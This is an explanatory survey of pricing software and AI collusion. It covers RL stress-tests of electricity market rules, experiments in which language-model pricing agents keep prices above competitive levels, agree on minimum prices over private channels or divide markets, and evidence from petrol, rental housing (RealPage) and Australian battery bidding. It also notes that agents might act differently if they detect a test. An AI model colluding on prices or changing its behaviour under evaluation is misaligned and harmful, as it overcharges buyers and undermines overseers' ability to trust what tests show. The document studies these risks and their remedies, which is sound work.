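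*How to Use Reinforcement Learning to Facilitate Future Electricity Market Design?* (2023) describes a procedure with many learning bidders. Each bidder bids in the day-ahead market, receives the resulting prices and bids again in real time. It then pays a penalty for errors in forecasting renewable output and updates its strategy. Several bidders that adapt to one another can reveal problems that a single attacker would not, but make it harder to tell which bidder caused them.

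A search that finds no loophole is weak evidence that none exists. When the researchers repeated the reactive-power experiment with another learning method, it found no loophole, although all 15 of the original agents had succeeded in the same market. An operator who had used only the second method would have approved a flawed rule. A sensible precaution is to test each method first on a known loophole, such as the inc-dec game available to the northern plant with running costs of €45. An agent free to choose its offers should find the game there, and should stop profiting from it once north and south have separate prices. If it can't find the game, its failure to find a loophole in a new rule is not evidence that the rule is sound.

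The researchers suggest two fixes for the reactive-power market but tested neither. One is a less heavily loaded network, and the other is letting the operator exceed limits slightly when keeping to them costs too much. With these softer limits, an operator that refuses to pay a manipulator's price also leaves a real voltage problem uncorrected. Retraining the agents under different limits would show how much manipulation each limit prevents and how far customers' voltage would fall as a result.

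Operators have an advantage in this search. The agents needed 200,000 training steps, which would take almost six years in a market that runs every 15 minutes, so a firm could hardly learn the strategy by trial and error on the real grid. It would need a simulator, and the researchers note that their training method requires a model of the whole system, which the operator has and a potential attacker does not. They left open whether an agent could learn without one. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent needed little data and no model of the market, which is a reason not to rely on attackers' lack of a model for protection.

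## Experiments with language-model agents in markets

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs had to train for the equivalent of years in a market before their prices settled, whereas a language-model agent can start setting prices as soon as a firm writes its instructions. Since late 2023, researchers have repeated the pricing experiments with language models, mostly in the same simulated market. Some of the models they tested are now several generations old.

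### Two sellers and two prompts

Later experiments in this area followed the design of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The paper used Calvano and colleagues' market, in which two sellers each have a cost of 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 set each seller's price. The main data come from December 2023 and January 2024.

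GPT-4 has no memory between calls, so in each period the agent again receives its goal, its cost, a price ceiling, and the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods. It also receives the "plans and insights" it wrote one period earlier. It then explains its reasoning, writes new plans and sets a price. The two agents cannot exchange messages, and the researchers do not tell them how demand depends on price or that the competitor is also a program.

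Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both make the user's long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentions coordination or retaliation. The first, called the profit prompt here, adds that the agent should explore many strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second, the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that pricing below the competitor will typically lead to more sales.

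The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 periods each time. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the competitive benchmark. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. In a market that sets a price every five minutes, 300 periods would take only 25 hours.

When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit prompt whether undercutting usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes. They already had the information about demand that only the undercutting prompt states, so the difference in wording affected whether they acted on it. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without thinking about competition, and asking the model beforehand would not reveal the risk. When asked such a question in October 2024, GPT-4 said it would not help a user collude.

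Fish and colleagues report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, when demand is noisy, and when the two sellers use different kinds of pricing agent. They found similar results in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so bidders gain if they all bid low.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, again with 21 runs per prompt, and found a similar effect of the prompt, but high prices were less common. Prices were significantly higher with the profit prompt, but only 76% of those runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Prices therefore depend on the model as well as the prompt.

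### What the agents wrote about price wars

To study why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the plans that agents wrote in the main experiment. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may not drive its behaviour, so the researchers tested whether the sentences in an agent's plans affected its prices. They reset each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it set the next price. On average, the price was 0.039 higher than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting, inserted in the same way, lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both cases, so the erasure cannot explain why the price rose in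 one and fell in the other.

The plans therefore influence the price, but the effect of 0.039 is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and it applies to a single price early in the game. The effect of concern about price wars could add up over many periods, but this test does not show that it accounts for most of the elevation in prices.

Fish and colleagues also measured how each agent's price followed its rival's. With the profit prompt, a rival price 0.10 lower in one period was associated with an agent price about 0.01 lower in the next. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments.

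However, the response looks too weak to deter undercutting. Because agents also tend to stay near their own last price, a rival's response to a lasting cut builds up over time, but even with the profit prompt, the rival would eventually match only about 20% of the cut. With that response, a seller that permanently lowered its price from the monopoly level to 1.60 would earn about 14% more per period. By that calculation, the agents kept prices high partly because they overlooked a profitable cut, as in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's simulations. But the calculation relies on average responses to ordinary price changes, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a much stronger reaction. Forcing one agent to undercut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would help settle this.

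Garra's runs make the link between retaliation and high prices even less clear. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed its rival's prices more closely with the undercutting prompt, which produced the lower prices. Its prices also changed so slowly that the same calculation implies almost complete matching in the long run under both prompts, although this estimate is imprecise. Two sellers can match each other's prices at a low level as well as at a high one.

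### More sellers and unlike sellers

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when there are more sellers or when the sellers differ. The figures here come from the January 2026 version. Most of the paper's experiments use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available 32-billion-parameter model, in the same market as before. Each condition has ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ends early once all prices have stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

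The prompt gives "patient" agents a discount factor of 0.95 and "myopic" agents a factor of zero, which should make the myopic agents disregard future periods. Two myopic agents settled at the competitive price, while two patient agents settled 22% above it.

Keppo and colleagues report price elevations of 36% for three patient sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. They measure all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Competition is stronger with more sellers, so the right benchmarks are lower. The last two columns of the table show the elevation recalculated from the same demand function.

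| Patient sellers | Final price | Elevation as reported | Competitive price for this number of sellers | Elevation above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

The five sellers never met the convergence criterion, and 1.51 is the average of the lowest price in the last period. Even the lowest price was therefore about 15% above the competitive price on average, so the reported 3% makes the market look more competitive than it was. The trend from three sellers to five still fits the theory that collusion becomes harder with more firms.

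The increase from two sellers to three does not fit it. Under the same demand function, a monopolist controlling all three sellers would choose a price of 2.00. This round number may also have been easier for the agents to converge on without communicating.

Keppo and colleagues then changed one of the two agents. They repeated some of these experiments with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from 2025, in five runs per condition:

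| Pair of agents | DeepSeek, final price | GPT-5-mini, final price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
| Both myopic | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |

With DeepSeek, differences in patience or data removed more than half of the price elevation. The paper's policy proposals, which are based mainly on this result, include restricting data exchange between competitors and checking whether a merger would give formerly different sellers the same pricing objectives.

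The results for GPT-5-mini give less support to the idea that differences protect buyers. Both mixed pairs charged more than the monopoly price of 1.93. If both agents charge 2.31, each earns only about 0.24 per period, barely more than the competitive profit of 0.22. If both charge 2.00, each earns 0.33. The difference in patience therefore lowered the price but probably raised the sellers' profit, because the two patient agents had charged far more than the most profitable price. The two myopic agents made the opposite mistake. They charged barely more than cost, when a price of 1.47 would have earned them far more. Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by the level and stability of the price, but these measures cannot distinguish such mistakes from successful coordination.

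The price also ended above the competitive level when the models differed in size. When the 32-billion-parameter model competed against a 14-billion-parameter version, the price ended 21% above that level, although it took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held a steady price early on, while the smaller one experimented before following it.

A language model paired with a Q-learning program never reached a stable high price. Prices ended about 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above it when the program kept learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the Q-learning program cannot interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But they had trained the Q-learning program against another Q-learning program, and in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, even Q-learning programs paired with each other needed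 far more than 1,000 periods to recover from a change of partner. The failure may therefore show how agents behave when they first meet, and does not establish that the two kinds of program could never keep prices high together.

### The connection between the model and the market

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the way firms connect a model to the market can determine whether prices stay high. Of two firms that buy the same model, one might ask it for a price in every period and show it every past price, while the other, to save money, might ask it for a new strategy only occasionally and show it a summary.

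Their main market is a harder test than the one in the earlier experiments. The sellers offer identical products and the one with the lower price wins every customer, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. Most standard learning programs do end up pricing near cost. Excluding pairs that included one learning rule, 20 of 21 pairs were pricing competitively after ten million periods.

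Some language-model agents set one price per period after seeing the full history, including the rival's prices. They kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. The researchers also tested agents that saw only a summary of their own past profits and chose a probability for each possible price every 25 periods. These agents moved towards the competitive price. If prices changed every five minutes, a firm using these agents would consult its model about once every two hours.

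The two set-ups differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most. Hiding the rival's prices could make a price cut harder to notice, but less frequent decisions could also slow any response to it. Keppo and colleagues' experiment with unequal data changes only what one agent sees, so it is better evidence that visibility matters.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed the two kinds of set-up, prices sometimes followed a pattern the researchers call "anchor-and-harvest". One agent holds a very high price, and the other learns how far to undercut it to win customers at a profit. The first agent then briefly cuts its price to make some sales before raising it again. Both prices can stay above cost even though the agents regularly undercut each other, so frequent undercutting does not prove that competition is healthy.

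In the same study, language models earned more than standard learning programs, which gives firms a reason to adopt them. They earned more because they adapted faster and could undercut rivals that were still experimenting. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what each of their other possible prices would have earned. A simple search procedure, which favoured recently profitable prices and rarely tried higher ones, explained much of the undercutting, so some behaviour that looks strategic may need little reasoning.

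### When agents can send messages

All the high prices described so far arose without any communication except through prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment, published in August, that compared agents that could talk to each other with agents that could not. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed three to eight agents in a pricing game with the same wholesale cost of 10. Each agent aimed to maximise its own profit.

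With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once, without being told to. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each seller would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without direct communication, by matching each other's prices to the penny through a public list. The evidence for this is weaker, because sellers with the same cost would also charge the same price under perfect competition, and the post does not state how far prices were above 10. It also does not name the models used in the pricing game.

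Anthropic attributes the loss of competition partly to the agents' similarity. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents running on the same model independently chose the same name for a piece of their work. Two pricing agents with the same model and similar information might likewise arrive at the same high price without any threats or messages. But similarity can also break cooperation. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others, they all betrayed one another at the same moment, even though they could talk.

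Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, also saw explicit coordination. Fish and colleagues cite its 2026 post about Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, as a case where language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. A firm that gives its pricing agent an email account would create the same opportunity, even if it did not intend the agent to contact competitors.

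None of these experiments shows how an agent would set prices if nobody asked it to seek profit. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, Garra and Anthropic all made profit the goal. Bichler and colleagues call some of their prompts neutral, but they mean only that the prompts do not tell the agent to coordinate on high prices. The agents were doing what their owners wanted, and judging by the prompts, the owners had not asked for collusion.

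### Attempts to lower the prices

Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 to test three measures against high prices, with seven runs for each measure and prompt. One was a warning in the prompt that a regulator monitors the market and may penalise sustained high prices. Another subtracted expected damages from the profit that the agent saw. The third added a seller that chose a random price close to 1.47 in each period. These are the results for the profit prompt:

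| Measure | Average price | Position between competitive (0%) and monopoly price (100%) | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 8% | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses the lower competitive and monopoly prices that apply when the third seller is present. Garra describes the results as exploratory. The difference between the two prompts was no longer statistically significant under any of the three measures, but seven runs per prompt could easily miss a sizeable difference.

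The warning is easy to add but leaves most runs above the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues found a far stronger effect with GPT-5-mini. When they told two patient agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price, a seller would earn about a tenth of the competitive profit, so few firms would want such a prompt, and an authority would struggle to check whether they used it. The two results also show that a warning's effect is hard to predict when the model or wording changes.

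Under the damages rule, the probability of detection rises when the average price has been high over the past 25 periods. Each seller also accumulates damages from its overcharges, and these fade by 10% per period. The agent sees its profit minus the probability of detection times the accumulated damages, without an explanation. With Garra's settings, two sellers that kept to the monopoly price would lose about half their profit and earn less than under competition. At a shared price of about 1.65, each would still earn roughly 20% more than under competition. The agents settled well below that price, so they did not find the best way to collude under the rule, though a more capable agent might.

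The rule is also much easier to apply in a simulation than in a real market. The simulated regulator knows the competitive price exactly and charges the penalty in every period. A real authority would have to estimate that price, and a fine imposed years later would not appear in the profit figures that an agent uses to choose its next price.

Adding the random seller had the largest effect, but Garra points out that this seller both disrupts coordination between the agents and takes customers from them, as any new competitor would. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, a third language-model agent raised the price to 2.00. Those experiments used a different model, but the contrast suggests that entry lowers prices only when the newcomer does not join the others at the high price.

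### Recall, recognition and electricity

Language models are trained on texts about price wars and cartels, so the agents may be repeating textbook accounts. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the agents reason their way to high prices or draw on their training data. This makes little difference to buyers, because the models that firms use in real markets are trained on the same texts. Fish and colleagues note that later models trained on articles and court cases about collusion by software could be more likely to avoid price cuts. The distinction does matter for predicting how the agents would behave in a market unlike those in the textbooks.

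It would be more damaging if the agents remembered the particular market that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, because most of the later experiments use its demand and cost figures. However, the agents do not receive the demand function, and Fish and colleagues multiplied all amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, so a remembered price would often have been wrong. Keppo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a one-off pricing problem with different figures and the full demand function. DeepSeek came within 5% of the correct price in at least 42 of 50 attempts, which suggests that it can work out a price when it has the information.

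A model might also detect that it is in an experiment. Keppo and colleagues' prompt gives the number of sellers and the current round, which resembles a classroom exercise more than a shop's accounts. Fish and colleagues' prompt is more natural and refers to a user who is selling a product. An agent that treated the market as a game might pursue profit more ruthlessly than it would with real customers, but one that detected signs of a test for collusion might price lower than usual. Researchers could check for these effects directly by running the same market twice, once as an obvious exercise and once with the invoices and messages of an ordinary business.

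The simulated markets are simple in other ways. Demand is steady in most runs, customers never complain, and no manager overrides a price that has earned too little for a week. Most experiments have only two sellers. Anthropic's market was the largest, with up to eight sellers, but Anthropic did not publish price levels for it.

None of these experiments simulates an electricity market, but their results on visible prices are the most useful for judging what might happen in one. Generators usually cannot see their rivals' latest offers, which should make coordination harder if other agents behave as DeepSeek did. This would be less of an obstacle in Australia, where a firm could give its agent the detailed data that the market operator publishes.

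Generators also choose how much to sell and where, not only the price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 that come closer to this decision. Language-model firms with a lasting memory repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell. They sought profit and could not communicate directly, but they came to divide the market by specialising in different products. Two companies that each own plants in both the north and the south could similarly divide a power market, each holding back output in the other's region. A test would need local prices and transmission lines at capacity, as in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulated grid, and a benchmark that separates the agents' coordination from the market power each company already has.

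## What statistics on deployed systems show

Researchers who study pricing software in real markets often do not know which firms use it. They have to compare prices before and after the software arrived, or between firms with and without it, and then rule out other causes of the difference. The first large comparison of this kind was of petrol prices.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so competitors' software can follow every change and researchers have a detailed record. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this record in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. The software's suppliers claim that it learns from past prices, sales and costs, and that most customers let it run without human intervention.

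No public list shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude-oil prices and to local weather. For each of these four markers, they found the week when it changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary with the same title that about 20% of stations met this test and that most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

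The timing is more convincing than the 20% figure, because random dates would not cluster in the summer when the software went on sale. Chance could produce a figure similar to the 20%, unless the test also ignored weak changes. If each station's four dates fell at random over three years, two of them would be within four weeks of each other at roughly a quarter of stations.

Stations that adopt the software may also differ from those that don't. For example, growth in a suburb might lead a station both to buy software and to raise its margin, the gap between its price and its costs. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters often help stations pay for new technology regardless of local conditions. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%. The estimate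 would be misleading if a headquarters that bought the software also changed its pricing policy in other ways.

Assad and colleagues found that margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with a rival in their local market. Better demand forecasts or a brand-wide decision to charge more should have raised margins at monopoly stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. This is hard to attribute to better forecasting, which should help a station whatever software its neighbour uses.

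### Why the percentages differ

Sources give different figures for the size of the increase. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave two figures in a July 2020 draft, and Assad and colleagues revised both in September. Ershov used another figure in a 2024 talk announced by MSI (2024), a marketing research organisation.

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
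|---|---|---|
| Draft, July 2020 | 12% | Nearly 30% (two stations) |
| Draft, September 2020 | 9% | 28% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov, June 2023 | About 15% | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Ershov's talk, July 2024 | Not given | 30% (two or three stations) |

Some citations differ because the researchers revised their estimates, and others because writers quote different columns. AEMC, citing a 2020 draft, gives 9% and 29%. The abstract of the published version gives no percentages, but it does state that margins rise only where stations have rivals and all of them adopt. That finding is safer to cite than any single figure.

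These increases are also in the margin, not the price. If a station's costs are €1.30 per litre and it charges €1.40, a 40% rise in its margin adds four cents to the price, or about 3%.

### The delay and the response to price cuts

The economics blog econlife (2020), describing an early draft, reports that margins took about a year to rise and that the researchers suspected the programs needed this time to learn collusive tactics. Better forecasts should raise margins sooner, so the delay somewhat supports their suspicion.

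A year is much less time than the simulated programs took, however. At one price every five minutes, Calvano and colleagues' programs would typically have needed eight years. The petrol software had less to learn once in use, because its suppliers train it on historical data. The delay may also have had causes other than learning. Managers may have overridden the software until they trusted it, or brands may have changed their pricing in other ways during the year.

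In markets where every station adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to answer an increase. Because the researchers used response speed to identify adopters, the faster response is partly a result of their method. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases. That difference is consistent with a threat against undercutting, but also with simple price matching, which makes undercutting unprofitable even if no program has learned to punish it.

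Clark and Ershov call the response "somewhat analogous" to a punishment strategy, and say they know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any brand or software firm in the study. They could not observe whether neighbouring stations used the same program. They recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether the effect comes from a common supplier or from separate programs.

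Petrol retailers can also coordinate without learning software. AEMC cites Byrne and de Roos's study of Perth, where tacit collusion raised retailers' margins by up to 57% between 2010 and 2015. BP led price increases until its rivals learned to follow. An increase in margins alone could therefore come from coordination without learning software, so the German result depends on the differences between stations.

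### Price wars and resets among online sellers

Pricing software can lower prices as well as raise them. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares online sellers before and after they started using tools that change prices automatically. The sellers cut their prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by nearly 10%.

Companies that supply such tools responded by developing "resetting" strategies. Suppose two sellers of the same kettle keep undercutting each other by a few cents until the price falls from $40 to $30. One seller's program then raises its price back to $40. The other seller's program is set to stay just below its rival, so it raises its price to $39.95, and the undercutting starts again. When a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

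That increase could cancel the initial saving. A $100 product would fall to about $90 and then return to just over $100, although the two estimates may not concern the same products. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, and that cycles could become much more common if the available tools stay the same. Cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even though Musolff looked at products that had at least one seller using a repricing tool.

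The evidence that software can get rivals to raise prices is more direct here than in the petrol study. However, people at the software companies designed the resets to escape price wars, so this is not evidence of autonomous learning. A regulator might therefore find the strategy in a product's settings, which may not be possible with a program that learned on its own to keep prices high.

### Rents and the RealPage case

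RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to many competing American landlords. Federal prosecutors said the software drew on confidential data from competing buildings, enabling landlords to compete less and charge more, according to ProPublica. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that North Carolina's attorney general alleged landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

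In the alleged scheme, the landlords would be coordinating through their common supplier, so no program would need to learn to collude. That is closer to explicit collusion than anything in the petrol study.

The share of apartments that use pricing software does not measure how much the software raised rents. If a building with the software charges $1,600 and a similar one without it charges $1,500, the difference could come from coordination or from the program detecting a citywide shortage of apartments sooner. Data from a weak market would help separate these explanations, because a program that only forecasts well should also cut rents sooner when demand falls. Comparing the two buildings could also understate the harm, because a landlord without the software can charge more when its neighbours do.

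The lawsuits have produced several settlements but no finding on this question. Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators in late 2022. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements of nearly $360 million. The notice from the renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), covers leases between October 2018 and November 2025. It states that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court has not decided who is right. The parties negotiated the sum, so it is not an estimate of the overcharge.

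The federal government and RealPage proposed their own settlement in November 2025, and a judge approved it in May 2026. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Based on MLex's summary, the settlement appears to allow training on older data.

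Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), published in November, reports that a federal court let a coalition of states proceed with claims against RealPage and three landlords. Some landlords have settled separately, including LivCor, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blackstone, which agreed in June to pay nine states $7 million (Atkins, 2026, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The District of Columbia has also settled with several landlords, but its case against RealPage and others no longer has a trial date because the judge cancelled the one set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

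A federal judge in New Jersey allowed the state's antitrust claims against RealPage and most of the landlords to proceed because the state alleged that all but one landlord had largely ceded pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*). In July 2026, a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to revive a lawsuit over Atlantic City hotels. According to Morrison Foerster, the court relied on allegations that the hotels supplied current private data to a common platform, knew their competitors did too, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. Both courts decided only whether the allegations were sufficient for a case to continue. Neither ruling establishes that the firms coordinated, or that a judge would treat separate programs using public data the same way.

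### Auto-bidding in Australia

In Australia's National Electricity Market, information about competitors is public, as in German petrol, and software suppliers serve many firms, as in American housing. The Australian Energy Regulator reported in August 2026 that auto-bidding accounts for the vast majority of rebids by renewable plants and batteries. It warned that the software could lead to undesirable market outcomes if firms used it without safeguards. It also expects each firm that uses an outside supplier to bid independently, based on its own equipment and commercial aims, and to keep records of the program's instructions.

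The figure shows that automation is widespread, but not how sophisticated the programs are, because the regulator's definition includes both simple fixed rules and learning systems. The figure also counts rebids instead of electricity sold, and a battery may rebid far more often than a coal plant. The AEMC cites a count of well over a million bids in October 2021, an average of more than 110 per five-minute interval.

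AEMC's staff research on collusion risk appeared more than a year after it was completed, according to RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*. The research bases its argument on features of the market and does not test bidding data for collusion. Its example of generators moving a tenth of their output to higher price bands is only an illustration. Its evidence that collusion has raised prices comes from the petrol studies from Germany and Perth.

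The researchers argue that waiting until collusion occurs is unacceptable, detecting it may be prohibitively expensive, and restricting the software altogether would give up its benefits. They look for less drastic measures, such as publishing only the information generators need to bid efficiently, making it easier for new plants to enter, and helping consumers respond to prices. They also suggest labeling each bid to show whether an auto-bidder produced it, and recommend a working group with the energy and competition regulators.

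Publishing less information would make it harder for generators to monitor each other, but a small battery owner may need the same data to decide when to charge. New competitors and demand that responds to prices avoid that trade-off, and they would reduce market power even if no program ever colluded.

### The case for battery software

The strongest opposition to these concerns comes from people who think the software can break up a concentrated market. *Bidding algorithms*, an essay in the energy newsletter Currently Speaking, adds figures to AEMC's point that the software saves new entrants the cost of a trading team. According to the essay, large batteries earned an average of $150,000 per megawatt in 2024. At that rate, a 100 MW battery would have earned $15 million, but a 5 MW one only $750,000, which would cover little of the cost of employing traders around the clock.

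Results from the market support much of this argument. Energy-Storage.news' *‘One market into many’* summarises the regulator's 2026 performance report:

| | Start of 2021, or 2021 | End of 2025, or 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of large batteries | 261 MW | 6,100 MW |
| Share of time that batteries set the price | About 1% | 16.3% |
| Same share in Queensland's evening peak | About 1% | 25.5% |

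Wholesale prices were lower in 2025 than in 2024 at all times of day. The regulator attributed the fall in evening prices partly to new batteries offering power at mid-range prices, and found that new battery capacity was reducing market concentration at peak times. The market operator reports that the gap between the prices at which batteries buy and sell fell by 85% in a year, to AU$51 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026. Based on that percentage, the gap was about AU$340 a year earlier.

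These results show what happened when a lot of battery capacity entered the market, but they cannot show how much the software contributed. Currently Speaking says that every large battery uses some kind of bidding platform, so, unlike with German petrol stations, there is no group without software for comparison. Prices might have fallen further if the same batteries had used programs that competed harder.

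Currently Speaking also gives several reasons why tacit collusion is unlikely. Battery owners can impose their own limits on the software, and their goals differ. One may be protecting a retail business from high prices, while another has sold its battery's services under a long contract. These differences should make a common strategy harder to find, especially if owners do override the software.

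The essay's two other reasons are weaker. It says a battery could profit by departing from the group's strategy, but the threat of retaliation can remove that incentive. It also argues that suppliers have little reason to write software that colludes, because this would be illegal and would bring customers only small gains. But the repricing companies Musolff studied had a reason to help their customers escape price wars, and the legal position in Australia is less clear than the essay suggests.

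New batteries also do less for competition if the established companies control them. RenewEconomy reports that these companies control many of the batteries under construction. The regulator found more diverse ownership, but found that a few large providers still control much of the capacity that can fill gaps when wind and solar output is low.

### Scarcity, market power or coordination

In the June quarter of 2025, the electricity price averaged AU$478 per MWh when batteries set it, nearly three times the average when gas plants did, according to RenewEconomy. Batteries try to sell when power is most valuable, so they would set some very high prices even in a perfectly competitive market, though the article presents the difference as a sign of their market power.

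The three-plant example shows what would distinguish the possible causes. Each plant can produce 100 MW. The cost is $10 for A, $40 for B and $50 for C, and the price is $200 in every case.

| Cause | What happens | Idle capacity that could serve customers for less than $200? | Would a slightly lower offer have earned more in this auction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | All three plants run at full output, and the price rises until some customers stop using power | No | No |
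| Market power | The line from the north is full, and only C can supply the last 20 MW in the south | Yes, at C | No, because C would sell the same amount for less |
| Coordination | The line is clear, and B and C share 80 MW | Yes, at B and C | Yes, B would earn $12,720 instead of $6,400 |

The last column is the most informative, because a firm that coordinates gives up an immediate profit in the hope of keeping the price high. A firm that bids badly gives up the same profit by mistake, so the pattern justifies further investigation but does not prove coordination. The last two columns are much harder to fill in for a battery, because its real cost is the later sale it gives up.

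Costs can change too. Average prices in 2025 were higher than in 2021 in every region except Queensland, with most of the difference in the evening and overnight. The regulator found that high coal prices limited the improvement overnight in Queensland and New South Wales. More expensive fuel raises the competitive price, so an observer who used 2021 prices as the benchmark would mistake part of the increase in fuel costs for an overcharge.

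The regulator also found that competition remains more limited overnight and in the evening peak. AEMC has heard anecdotally that some firms leave an auto-bidder running overnight without a trader, which breaks the rules. If so, some of the least supervised bidding happens when there is least competition. Those hours would be a sensible place to look for coordination, but market power could also explain high prices at those times.

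The staff research and the performance report leave open whether bidding programs in Australia have learned to collude. A study like the German one would need data on when each firm adopted its software and what kind it was. The labels that AEMC suggests for automated bids would supply some of this data. Researchers could then use the hours when full transmission lines leave a single firm without local rivals as the monopoly comparison. If prices rose after adoption even in those hours, better forecasting or the firm's own market power would be the more likely cause. If prices rose only when several firms with learning software competed, the rise would be much harder to explain without some interaction between their programs.

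## Case reports of exploited rules and grid disturbances

Comparisons of prices across many firms rarely reveal why any one firm acted as it did, but investigators of a single case can learn more by requesting emails, bid records and equipment settings. In the cases below, people planned the conduct or installed equipment with fixed settings, so the cases are evidence of which rules reward harmful bids and which devices can switch off together, but not evidence that learning systems have exploited either. The cases also cannot show how common such conduct is, because investigators write only about what somebody noticed.

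### JPMorgan's bids for make-whole payments

A power plant can lose money when a grid operator schedules it to run. If the plant asks for $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operators in California and the Midwest pay it the $20 difference. This "make-whole" payment lets a plant follow the operator's schedule without losing money. But it covers the price the plant asked for, which can be higher than its costs. In California, plants asked for a lump sum for running at their lowest stable output and a separate price for each megawatt-hour above that. The lump sum could be up to twice a plant's estimated costs.

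The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in the United States, describes one case in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013). In 2010, a subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan Chase had the right to submit bids for two gas-fired units at Huntington Beach in southern California. From January to August, the grid operator rarely used the units and they lost money. In September, JPMorgan's staff changed the bids.

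For one unit, JPMorgan asked for $8,199 for the first 91 MWh, or about $90 per MWh, when the market price averaged $30 to $35. For each additional MWh it asked for −$30, the lowest price allowed, in effect offering to pay the operator to take the energy. If the unit could produce 200 MWh in an hour, the whole offer would come to $8,199 − 109 × $30 = $4,929, or about $25 per MWh. That looked cheaper than the market price, so the auction selected the unit.

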